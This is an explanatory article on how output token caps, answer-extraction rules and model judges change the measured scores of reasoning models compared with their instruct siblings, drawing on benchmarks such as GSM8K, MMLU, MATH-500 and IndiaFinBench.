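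On MATH-500, the crossover for Qwen3-8B comes at a larger cap. At 2,048 tokens, the model scored 68.4% with thinking off and 54.8% with it on. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 68.6% with thinking off and 71.0% with it on. Thinking's 2.4-point lead at 4,096 tokens amounts to 12 questions. Nie and colleagues found differences of 5 to 10 points between runs on different hardware, so the exact crossover is uncertain. With thinking on at 2,048 tokens, the model scored 54.8% on one type of GPU and 44.0% on another.

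In the lower-scoring of those runs, the model solved 81.4% of the easiest problems and 21.6% of the hardest. A tight cap therefore removes the most thinking-mode answers on the hard problems, where reasoning should help most.

Thinking can improve scores substantially when the trace fits under the output cap. On 1,187 questions from five tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B with a 256-token cap scored 49.9% with thinking off and 16.6% with it on. At 1,024 tokens, the scores were 75.1% and 73.6%. At 2,048 tokens, they were 75.1% and 86.0%, and thinking raised the score on questions about dates by 30 points.

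*Sanzaru* (2026) found a similar dependence in a newer model. The paper tests whether teams of AI agents can coordinate when they have different information and limited communication. Teams run by Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap on thinking. Thinking therefore raised the success rate by 10 percentage points with the cap and 39 without it.

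### What a partial trace is worth

An interrupted reasoning trace may still help a model answer, or it may leave the model worse off than not reasoning at all. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broken Chains* that incomplete reasoning can mislead a model. For each model and way of answering, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount on AIME problems.

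At half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% right with a reasoning trace and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. At 30% of the usual length, it got 7% and 47%, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash got 17% with its trace cut to a tenth of its length and 67% with no reasoning. Grok 4.1 was the exception, scoring 83% at a tenth of its usual length.

These figures show that cutting a trace short can lower accuracy more than skipping it, but they don't show that the partial trace misled the model. The paper doesn't describe any step that prompts the model for an answer when it reaches the limit. Without one, even a model that was reasoning correctly would score zero if it had no tokens left to state its result. The percentages are all consistent with a set of only 30 problems, though the largest gaps are too big to come from one or two of them. The conditions also had different absolute limits,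 because each budget was a fraction of that condition's own length.

To separate the two explanations, an evaluator has to ask for an answer after the interruption. Nie and colleagues did this on GSM8K. They let Qwen3-8B think for 256 tokens, then gave the trace to the same model with thinking off and allowed another 256 tokens for the answer. It scored 67.6%, well above the 18.0% it got without the second pass but below the 87.0% it got in that experiment with no trace.

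The second pass may have done worse because it stated an answer immediately without working the problem out, rather than because the partial trace misled it. The whole procedure averaged 263 tokens, and the trace took about 255 of them, so the second pass wrote only about eight tokens, compared with 147 for the model working without a trace.

Longer partial traces can be very useful. On 64 MATH-500 problems where Qwen3-8B was still reasoning after 4,096 tokens, using a rule to extract an answer from the unfinished trace gave 37.5% accuracy. When the model answered with thinking off after reading the same traces, accuracy was 68.8%. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about images and video, is also evidence against a general harm from capped thinking. It allowed 13 recent open models a single thought of at most 2,048 tokens, without telling them the limit. Thinking raised accuracy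 on images for all 13.

### Ways to keep the cap from deciding the score

The simplest remedy is to give only reasoning models a larger cap, as Artificial Analysis does in its tests. Developers sometimes use different limits in training too. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum sequence length of 16,384 tokens for the Instruct model's reinforcement learning and 40,960 for the Thinking model's. Holding both models to the smaller limit would test the Thinking model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

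A larger cap works when traces are long but do end, as with Qwen3-4B on AIME25, but it doesn't work for every model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different length penalties and tested them on four maths benchmarks with limits of 32K and 64K tokens. The truncation rates barely changed, so most responses that ran past 32K also ran past 64K.

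Those responses were probably no longer making progress. If doubling an already large cap helps few of them, the evaluator can reasonably count the rest as failures of the model, but has to run the model with the larger cap at least once to find out.

Stating the limit in the prompt is easier but unreliable. In an experiment reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 to think for a given number of tokens, to within 100, on AIME problems. The model didn't keep to the budget, and its accuracy didn't correlate with the number requested.

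Another approach is to force an answer when the model reaches the cap. The software stops the trace, inserts the marker that closes it and adds a phrase such as "Final Answer:", as in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025). Every response then contains something to grade, but the score mixes the ability to solve a problem with the ability to guess from unfinished work, in proportions that depend on the cap.

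*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports how often its output cap cut traces off. The researchers had planned to use a cap that let 90% of traces finish. No model met that target in a trial with 2,048 tokens, but they used that cap throughout and forced answers from the cut-off traces. In one comparison of two training methods, 25.7% of one model's traces reached the cap, compared with 12.5% of the other's. The researchers therefore present their results as descriptive and warn that differences in truncation affect them.

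Evaluators can also set separate token budgets for thinking and answering, so that thinking doesn't use up the room for the answer. *REChart* (2026), a study of models that edit charts by writing code, lets the model think for up to a chosen number of tokens, then inserts a request to stop and allows 4,096 tokens for the code. With thinking off, the model skips the first stage and gets the same 4,096 tokens. The evaluator can therefore vary the thinking budget without changing the answer budget. Because the total budgets are no longer equal, the evaluator has to report the extra tokens used for thinking.

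Nie and colleagues built a more elaborate version for MATH-500. Qwen3-8B first tried each problem with thinking off and a cap of 512 tokens. If it didn't finish, it tried again with thinking on for up to 4,096 tokens. If the trace was still incomplete, the model was given that trace and generated an answer with thinking off. This method scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for thinking under a shared cap of 4,096 tokens. With a larger answer budget and a retry when extraction failed, the method reached 78.8%.

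This is a good way to use a hybrid model, but it doesn't compare the modes well because the 74.0% is a joint score. The first attempt, with thinking off, settled 216 of the 500 problems. The same paper also reports a GSM8K test that supposedly reserved half of a 512-token cap for the answer and found no benefit. However, the test's accuracy, average length and truncation rate are identical to those of the ordinary 512-token run, which suggests that the reservation never took effect.

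### When a larger output cap shortens the input

A model's context window has to hold both the input and the output. This hardly matters for short maths questions, but with long documents, making room for a reasoning trace can leave less room for the document. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks with documents of roughly 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

With thinking on, they allowed 32K tokens of output for models with a 256K context window and 8K for most other models. With thinking off, they allowed 1K. When a document didn't fit in the remaining space, they removed text from its middle. A model with a 256K window could read about 255K tokens with thinking off but only 224K with it on, so more text was removed from the longest documents when thinking was on.

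The instruct models also took the test a second time, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking and with the longer output limit. The results include four Qwen sibling pairs:

| Pair | Instruct, direct answer, 1K | Instruct, asked to think, 32K | Thinking, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 52.51 | 63.77 | 66.97 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 51.54 | 60.76 | 63.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 43.84 | 54.52 | 59.68 |
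| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 36.78 | 45.68 | 50.10 |

The instruct models trailed their siblings by 12 to 16 points when they had the short output cap and were told to answer directly. The gaps shrank to 3 to 5 points when the instruct models had the other prompt and the same cap as their siblings, a reduction of 67% to 78% with no change to the weights. Because the prompt and the cap changed together, the results don't separate their effects.

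More room to reason doesn't help every instruct model. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gained only 0.6 points when prompted to think, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs training in reasoning to benefit. The Qwen instruct models may well have had some of this training, since they write long solutions to hard maths problems without being prompted to.

### The case for and against a shared cap

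A service that must reply within a few seconds can't wait for a 10,000-token trace, so a score at the cap it will use is more relevant than one at 32K. For a product limited to 512 tokens on questions like those in GSM8K, the Qwen3-8B results clearly support turning thinking off. A shared cap also leaves the evaluator less freedom to favour one side.

That argument holds only if the cap comes from a real deployment. In *When are likely answers right?*, the cap came from the researchers' own computing constraints. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models mostly improved on HumanEval (a coding test), MMLU and MedQA (medical exam questions), and declined most sharply on IFEval. The researchers put these results in an appendix and used only the runs without thinking in their main analysis.

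A cap is also a poor substitute for a cost limit, because it restricts the longest response while cost depends on the average. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B needed a cap of 2,048 tokens for thinking to match the accuracy of the direct mode, but it used 744 on average. This was nearly five times what it used with thinking off, for no gain in accuracy, so the direct mode is more cost-effective here even apart from any truncation. Comparing the siblings at equal total tokens, with repeated attempts for the cheaper one, addresses cost more directly.

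A tight shared cap is hard to defend as a measure of ability, because it tests whether the model finishes within a limit it usually isn't told about. Qwen3-8B's score of 18.0% at 256 tokens is accurate for a service with that cap, but nearly useless as an estimate of how well the model does arithmetic with thinking on. Publishing scores at several caps, with the truncation rate for each, lets readers find the result that matches their own limit and see when raising the cap no longer changes the score.

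## Five ways of finding the answer in the same MMLU responses

Scoring software can mark a finished, correct response wrong if it fails to find the answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five extraction rules on reasoning models' responses to MMLU. Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with two of the rules, while Qwen3-14B came first with two others.

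### Comparing option letters or searching the text

*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the two traditional ways of scoring models on multiple-choice tests. Option-probability scoring counts the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, usually after a prompt that ends with "Answer:". The other way is to let the model write a response, then use a rule or a second model to extract its choice.

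Some evaluators compare the probabilities of the full options instead of the letters. For each option, the software adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

score(option) = Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) divides this sum by the option's length, so that short options don't win just because they are short.

The software returns a score even when a reasoning model is about to start its trace, because it compares only the permitted answers.

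*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide a failure. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Rescaling those five probabilities to add up to 1 still produces a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance.

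These models weren't writing reasoning traces, but the same check would expose the problem in a model that does write them. Guo and colleagues advise adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens. If the total is below one half on a typical question, the model is probably about to write something else. They also advise letting the model continue freely from that point to see what it writes.

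For models that answer directly, option-probability scoring sometimes works well. Verma got a below-chance MMLU score from Qwen3-14B with this method and a chat template, but the same method with a plain prompt and five example questions gave 75.8%, in line with the model's written answers. With the chat template, the gap between option probabilities and written answers also varied by model, at 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

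Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, found a larger difference. They averaged MMLU scores over 36 instruction-tuned models and got 39.9% from option probabilities and 62.0% from written responses that could include reasoning. When they told the models to write only the final answer, the average was still 59.4%. Most of the 22-point difference therefore came from the scoring method, not the chance to reason. On GSM8K, by contrast, the answer-only instruction lowered the average from 73.6% to 43.1%.

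If an evaluator scores an instruct model by option probabilities and its reasoning sibling by written answers, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the different methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also mixes methods, scoring open-weight models by option probabilities and closed ones by generated text because the closed models' probabilities aren't available.

### Five rules and three sizes of Qwen3

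Jo and colleagues, most of them at the Korean company NAVER, tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and two 8B models from DeepSeek. They used lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source evaluation program, with a temperature of 0.6 and an output cap of 4,096 tokens. If a rule found no answer, they counted the response as wrong.

| Rule | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| strict-match | A fixed phrase, such as "The answer is X" |
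| flexible-extract | An option letter in parentheses, such as "(C)", near the end |
| instructed-format | A letter in a labelled answer field, which the prompt requests |
| answer-is-correct | A wider range of phrases, such as "X is the answer" |
| last-extract | The last A, B, C or D that stands alone |

The team adapted strict-match and flexible-extract from the harness, and wrote answer-is-correct and last-extract to improve on them. The instructed-format rule follows Qwen's advice. It needs a different prompt, so its scores also reflect any resulting change in what the models wrote. When several passages matched, the rules took the last one, in case the model had corrected itself.

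One response from Qwen3-32B shows how the rules can give different results. It ended with "the correct answer is:" followed by the text of an option in mathematical formatting, without the option's letter.

- **strict-match** found nothing.
- **answer-is-correct** didn't recognise the formatted conclusion and took an answer from the reasoning trace instead.
- **instructed-format** found the formatted conclusion but returned the option's text, which doesn't match a reference letter.
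- **flexible-extract** found the right letter.
- **last-extract** returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text.

Over the whole benchmark, strict-match ranked the Qwen3 models 8B, 32B, 14B. Flexible-extract ranked them 8B, 14B, 32B, and answer-is-correct ranked them 14B, 32B, 8B. The 14B model also came first with last-extract. Qwen's models got unimpressive scores with the format Qwen recommends.

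The same team's results on MMLU-Pro show how far the scores can move:

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| flexible-extract | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| instructed-format | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 |
| last-extract | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| The harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |

The scores in the upper rows are low partly because Jo and colleagues designed the first five rules for MMLU's four options, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. The three highest-scoring rules all rank the models in the same order, with the largest first. Reasonable rules can therefore produce the same ranking, although a poor rule can change it.

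A rule can also favour one of two closely related models. On GSM8K, under the harness's flexible rule, Qwen3-8B scored 19.3% and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek trained, scored 85.1%. With answer-is-correct, Qwen3-8B scored higher, at 91.9% to 83.4%. The two models evidently write their answers differently, and reasoning and instruct siblings may do so too.

Some MMLU responses had no conclusion because they reached the cap before the trace ended. This happened in 2.8% (Qwen3-32B) to 6.8% (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B) of responses, mostly because the model was repeating itself. The phrase-based rule found no answer in 31% to 55% of these unfinished responses. The rules that look for a letter found one in more than 90% of them, but it was usually wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 26.6% of the unfinished responses counted as correct, about what guessing would give.

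### The same text, scored from 54.59% to 90.37%

Verma isolated the effect of extraction more cleanly by applying three extraction rules to the same saved responses. Qwen3-8B had answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K questions once, with a cap of 512 tokens.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| The number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
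| Phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equation; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule failed on responses where the final value came later than the marker. The phrase rule often matched an equation in the middle of the working. A reasoning trace has many more intermediate results, so a permissive rule like this could pick out the wrong value even more often. Verma doesn't conclude that taking the last number is always best. The test shows only that plausible rules fail in different ways, and it doesn't compare different kinds of model.

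The same rule can produce much larger errors for some models than for others. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told all 36 of their models to end with "Final answer:" and searched for that phrase. They compared the scores with the judgments of a larger model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 responses. On multiple-choice tests, the rule understated Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, and the model fell about 18 places in the ranking. For Gemma-3 27B, the rule was off by 0.1 points.

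Nearly all of Qwen3-32B's loss came after extraction. The software usually found the phrase, but what followed it didn't exactly match the reference letter. An evaluator who counted only the responses with no extracted answer would have missed the problem.

Better extraction doesn't always change the conclusions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an evaluation in which researchers improved their extraction rules for Korean and rescored every response, but the rankings within each question category stayed nearly the same. The researchers had deliberately counted extraction failures as wrong because they considered following a format part of what a model should be able to do in a language. That is reasonable for a test of general usefulness, but it makes the score a poor measure of knowledge or reasoning alone.

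### Answer Regeneration

Jo and colleagues propose asking the model for its answer again, a method they call Answer Regeneration:

1. The reasoning model responds to the question as usual.
2. The software gives the original prompt and the whole response back to the model, with "Answer:" added at the end and reasoning switched off.
3. On a multiple-choice test, the software compares the probabilities of the option letters at that point. On other tests, the model writes a short answer and a simple rule extracts it.

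This makes option-probability scoring usable again by applying it at a point in the reply where an answer would normally appear. Guo and colleagues used a similar repair in their forecasting test, starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised the typical total probability of the permitted answers above one half in all nine models tested. The forecasts became better than chance, but on one standard measure of error they were still slightly worse than always predicting 50%.

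On MMLU, Answer Regeneration gave higher scores than the best extraction rule for every model. Jo and colleagues also measured each model without reasoning, using option probabilities:

| Model | No reasoning, option probabilities | Reasoning, best rule | Reasoning, Answer Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
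| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | 80.7 |

The "best rule" is not the same for every model. It is answer-is-correct for Qwen3-32B and 14B, for example, and last-extract for Qwen3-8B.

For Qwen3-32B, reasoning appears to add 3.7 points with the best rule and 8.7 with Answer Regeneration. Neither figure is a good estimate of the gap between siblings, because the model without reasoning had to choose a letter immediately, whereas an instruct model can normally write out some working first.

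Part of the improvement could come from the unfinished responses. For Qwen3-32B, these made up 2.8% of the total, and the best rule already got 37.1% of them right. Getting the rest of them right would add only 1.8 points, so at least 3.2 of the 5.0 points gained must come from responses with a finished trace. The other four models have enough unfinished responses that these could account for the entire gain.

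Forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning can produce a wrong answer. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) analyses cases where this happened. In 30% of them, the model returned an intermediate value, such as a partial sum, and in 11% it made an error such as a wrong sign. These failures are less of a risk when the answer must be one of four letters.

To check the method by hand, the NAVER team sampled 300 responses on which the rules and Answer Regeneration disagreed, and labelled the answer each trace supported. Answer Regeneration matched the human labels far more often than the rules. The comparison leaves out responses with no definite answer or with several, which are some of the hardest to extract from. It also misses errors that both methods made.

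The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. Answer Regeneration was right in 16.3% of the disagreements that the team checked and the rule was right in 6.1%, so neither was right in more than three-quarters of them. On the full GSM8K test, Answer Regeneration scored highest for four of the five models, but answer-is-correct beat it for Qwen3-8B, 91.9% to 91.1%.

The method needs an extra call to the model for each question. On a multiple-choice test, the model has to reread a long response but generates almost nothing. More seriously, the method can change an answer the model has already stated, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge. The final score may then include a correction, or a new mistake, that no user would have seen.

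Testing different models in the second step gives some idea of how much this happens. When Gemma 3 1B read Qwen3-32B's responses and supplied the letters, the score was 86.9%, almost the same as the 87.1% from Qwen3-32B itself. Two other models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer gave 86.3% and 86.5%. Models this small can't get near those scores on MMLU by themselves, so they must mostly be reading the answer from the response.

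That doesn't hold as well for a weaker model's responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it supplied its own final letters and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B supplied them. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, may have corrected some answers instead of only reporting them. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both steps, because giving a final answer is part of what the benchmark measures.

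They also point out that Answer Regeneration ranks the Qwen3 models by size, and treat this as a sign that the method is more accurate. This is weak evidence. Larger models usually do better, but a benchmark is meant to test whether that is true, and a method that favoured larger models would produce the same order. The results with small readers are more convincing, because the order stays 32B, 14B, 8B when Gemma 3 1B supplies all the final letters.

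### Searching the whole response or only the part after the trace

In the example above, answer-is-correct took its answer from Qwen3-32B's trace, which it could not have done if the software had deleted the trace first. Evaluation tools now commonly have an option to delete traces. EleutherAI's harness gained one in July 2025, according to the release notes for *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces* explains how to delete them in an MMLU-Pro run.

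How much the choice of method matters depends on how often a model changes its answer within a response. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted the answers that three 32B reasoning models proposed in their traces on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-32B proposed an answer 6.9 times per trace on average, but only 10.7% of its traces contained more than one distinct answer. For Olmo 3 32B Think, the figures were 10.2 and about 16%.

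In most traces, then, any clearly stated answer is the same as the final one, so it matters little which one the software extracts. In the remaining traces, a rule that takes the first match may return an answer the model later rejected. Taking the last match avoids this only if the rule can match the wording of the model's conclusion.

Exposure is probably higher than 10.7%, because Cheng and colleagues counted only sentences that gave a definite answer, not guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X". A rule that looks for letters or short phrases can match those guesses too. Jo and colleagues note that such a rule can also fail on questions that ask which statement is *not* correct, because the trace may describe the other options as correct.

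Deleting the trace removes all these false matches. It also removes the answer if the model stated it clearly only in the trace, or never finished. The parser in *RFEval* (2026) searches the whole output when it finds no reasoning markers, and NVIDIA's tool by default keeps a trace that has no end marker. The software then searches only the text after the trace in finished responses but the full text of unfinished ones, so a single score can combine two extraction methods. Counting unfinished responses as wrong is harsher but easier to interpret, provided the evaluator reports how many responses were unfinished.

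Deleting the reasoning trace before searching for the answer treats the siblings differently. Many instruct models now reason at length in the visible response, where no marker separates the working from the answer. The answers they considered and rejected stay in the text that the software searches, while the reasoning model's are deleted. Searching the whole response from both models disadvantages the reasoning model, because it usually has much more text in which an extraction rule can pick the wrong answer.

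*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) deals with this by splitting responses from both kinds of model. The rules differ by model, and for models without a marked trace, everything after the last paragraph break counts as the answer. The software therefore receives a similar piece of text in each case, but if a model adds a closing remark in a new paragraph, that remark would be treated as the answer.

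### One extractor for both siblings

Jo and colleagues tested no instruct siblings, so their results don't show how much the choice of rule changes the gap between a reasoning model and an instruct model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied one rule to many models but did not compare them with reasoning siblings. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) comes closer to a method that would suit both kinds of model. Because reasoning models often ignore the requested format, it uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to extract every answer, but the models it applies this extractor to are reasoning models.

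An evaluator could do the same with a sibling pair by having one small model read the final answers of both. The results with Gemma 3 1B suggest that a model of this size can read answers to multiple-choice questions accurately enough, and it would have little ability to solve the problems itself. If each sibling read its own answers, the measured gap would also include any difference in their skill at this second step.

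The reader could still be better at finding answers in one sibling's style of response. Verma recommends checking any extractor against a human-labelled sample. For siblings, the sample should include responses from both models, and the error rate should be calculated separately for each. If the extractor misses 1% of one model's correct answers and 6% of the other's, it can create a gap of about five points between two equally accurate models.

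## DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B under string matching and a model judge

After grading software finds the answer in a model's output, it still has to check whether the answer is correct. On a benchmark about Indian financial regulation, changing the grading method moved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B from last place among twelve models to a tie for first with its instruct sibling, Llama-3.3-70B.

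DeepSeek made the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (R1-Distill-70B for short), by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on samples generated by DeepSeek-R1. Of the six distilled models in that release, it is the only one that started from an instruct model, so it is its instruction-tuned sibling with extra training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the distilled models, reports that they outperform the instruction-tuned originals.

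### Three scores for the same answers

In *IndiaFinBench*, Pall (2026) gave twelve models 406 questions, each with the passages needed to answer it. Of these, 174 ask what a rule requires, 92 need a calculation, 78 concern dates or the order of amendments, and 62 ask whether two passages contradict each other. Pall used the system prompt to tell the models to give only the answer, then scored one set of responses in three ways.

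- **String matching** accepts a response that is identical to the reference answer apart from case and punctuation, shares enough of its words, or contains exactly the same numbers. For contradiction questions, it compares the leading yes or no.
- **The judge alone** is Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. It reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. Its instructions are to ignore differences in format, wording and extra working, and to allow rounding within 1%. It doesn't review the contradiction questions, which keep their yes/no result.
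- **The combined rule** accepts a response if either string matching or the judge does.

| Model | String matching | Judge alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (10th) | 96.6% (tied 8th) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (11th) | 98.0% (tied 1st) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.3% (4th) | 94.3% (2nd) | 97.5% (tied 4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.6% (tied 8th) |
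| R1-Distill-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (tied 7th) | 98.0% (tied 1st) |

These ranks skip places after a tie but Pall's don't, so the paper lists Llama-3.3-70B as 10th under the judge alone. Llama-3.3-70B leads DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by 8.6 points with string matching, trails it by 3.7 with the judge alone, and ties with it under the combined rule.

In an earlier version of the paper, Pall took the string-matching result as evidence that training for reasoning doesn't transfer well to tracking regulatory amendments. IndiaFinBench's website, *Can language models read India’s financial law?*, still presented this as a finding in October 2026.

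### Correct answers that fail string matching

A typical correct answer that string matching rejects is "50%" when the reference has "fifty per cent". The two share almost no words, and the number check evidently doesn't convert words to digits. "365 days" fails against "three hundred and sixty-five days" for the same reason. A response that shows its calculation can also fail, because it contains numbers that the reference doesn't. For numerical questions, the prompt asked for calculation steps, although the system prompt asked for the answer only.

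Human answers can also fail string matching. When a second human annotator answered 16 of the numerical questions, only 43.8% of the answers matched the reference. In the mismatches that Pall reviewed, both people had computed the same values.

The scores by task also suggest that format contributes to the gap. On the contradiction questions, where the scorer needs only a yes or no, R1-Distill-70B scored 96.8% and Llama-3.3-70B 95.2%, a difference of one question. Llama-3.3-70B had its largest lead, 13.8 points, on questions about what a rule requires, where the reference is usually a phrase from the document. But the contradiction questions are a weak test of ability, since always answering "no" would score 85.5%.

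Some rejected answers are wrong. One regulation came into force 90 days after its publication on 1 September 2014. When asked for the date it came into force, R1-Distill-70B answered 29 November instead of 30 November. A judge that ignores format should still reject this answer.

### How the combined rule produces a tie

The combined score is the string-matching score plus the share of responses that only the judge accepts. That share can be no larger than the share that string matching rejected, so a model with many format errors can gain the most.

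| | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by string matching | 340 | 305 |
| Rejected by string matching, accepted by the judge | +58 | +93 |
| Combined score | 398 | 398 |
| Accepted by string matching, rejected by the judge | −38 | −23 |
| Judge alone | 360 | 375 |

Among the questions it reviewed, the judge accepted 93.9% of the reasoning model's answers that string matching had marked wrong, and 92.1% of the instruct model's. Since these rates were similar, the reasoning model caught up because it had more such answers to recover, 99 against 63. The judge accepted nearly everything, which put all twelve models between 94% and 98%, so a tie near the top is little evidence that two models are equally capable.

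The combined rule also counts a response as correct if it passes string matching, even when the judge rejects it. This adds 38 correct answers for Llama-3.3-70B and 23 for R1-Distill-70B compared with the judge alone. The reasoning model's entire lead under the judge alone comes from these rejections, so it disappears if the judge was wrong to make them. Pall's human checks don't appear to have included these responses.

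Other researchers use similar one-sided rules. In *Beyond Scalars* (2026), Llama-3-70B-Instruct judges only the responses for which string matching fails or is ambiguous. The paper argues that this limits the judge's influence to a small part of the data, and reports that a human agreed with over 95% of the 100 verdicts checked manually. But such a rule may send the judge a larger share of one sibling's responses than of the other's. On the 344 questions that Phi-4-mini reviewed in IndiaFinBench, it would send Phi-4-mini 29% of the reasoning model's responses and 18% of the instruct model's.

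### Did the judge accept too much?

Whether the siblings actually perform equally well depends on how many of the recovered answers are correct. For the earlier version of the paper, Pall had a human review 100 responses that string matching had rejected. The reviewer found that 52% of the responses on regulatory interpretation were correct, as were 56% on numerical questions and 32% on dates and amendments. Phi-4-mini accepted 80% to 94% of each model's rejected responses.

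Applying the human rates to both siblings would give R1-Distill-70B about 87% and Llama-3.3-70B about 91%, which would roughly halve the instruct model's lead. This check is rough because the audit was small and because using the same rates for every model assumes that the reasoning model's rejected answers are no more likely to be correct than its sibling's, which is the point in dispute.

Before using Phi-4-mini, Pall tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 874 rejected responses, and it accepted 78.4% of them. The two judges disagreed on 174 responses. Pall reviewed these by hand and agreed with Gemini on 56.9% and with Phi-4-mini on 43.1%. Fourteen of the 174 came from R1-Distill-70B. Phi-4-mini had accepted ten of these, and Pall considered seven of the ten wrong. Removing those seven would lower R1-Distill-70B's combined score from 98.0% to 96.3%, though a fair comparison would need the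 same correction for Llama-3.3-70B.

Two other people reviewed 62 of the disputed responses without knowing which model had written each one, and they agreed with each other on 82.3%, so human review doesn't settle every case either.

Pall also varied the rounding tolerance in the judge's instructions, and eleven of the twelve models scored lower with a 1% tolerance than with none. A judge that followed the instructions would have accepted at least as many responses with the tolerance as without it.

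| Tolerance | Llama-3.3-70B, judge alone | R1-Distill-70B, judge alone | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 95.6% | GPT-OSS 20B |
| 0.1% | 93.6% | 94.6% | GPT-OSS 20B and Kimi K2 |
| 1% | 88.7% | 92.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

R1-Distill-70B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B at all three settings, by 15 questions at 1% but only four or five at the two stricter settings. A wording change that should have made the judge more lenient lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 5.7 points, more than the largest of these gaps.

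*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested Phi-4-mini-Instruct and 15 other models as judges by comparing their verdicts with a program's on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Phi-4-mini-Instruct was right 88.2% of the time when it had to give its verdict within 10 tokens, and 87.6% when it could reason first. Errors in about one verdict in eight could cancel out between siblings, but they could also create a gap of 3.7 points if they affected one sibling more. The study can't show which is more likely for a reasoning model, because all the responses came from Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither of which is one.

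### Judges and reasoned answers

A judge might be especially likely to accept a wrong answer when the response shows plausible reasoning. Pall checked 28 of Gemini's verdicts by hand and found three errors, all on numerical questions with several steps. In each, Gemini accepted a wrong result that followed sound intermediate work. One response gave 19,000 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), but the reference answer was 33,000 crore.

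*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that a strict grading program was sometimes too harsh and a model judge too lenient. In a sample of 400 responses, the program never accepted a wrong answer but rejected some correct ones written in unusual forms. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave credit for unfinished work. This leniency raises the score of any condition that produces long partial solutions, which could include a reasoning model that often reaches its output limit.

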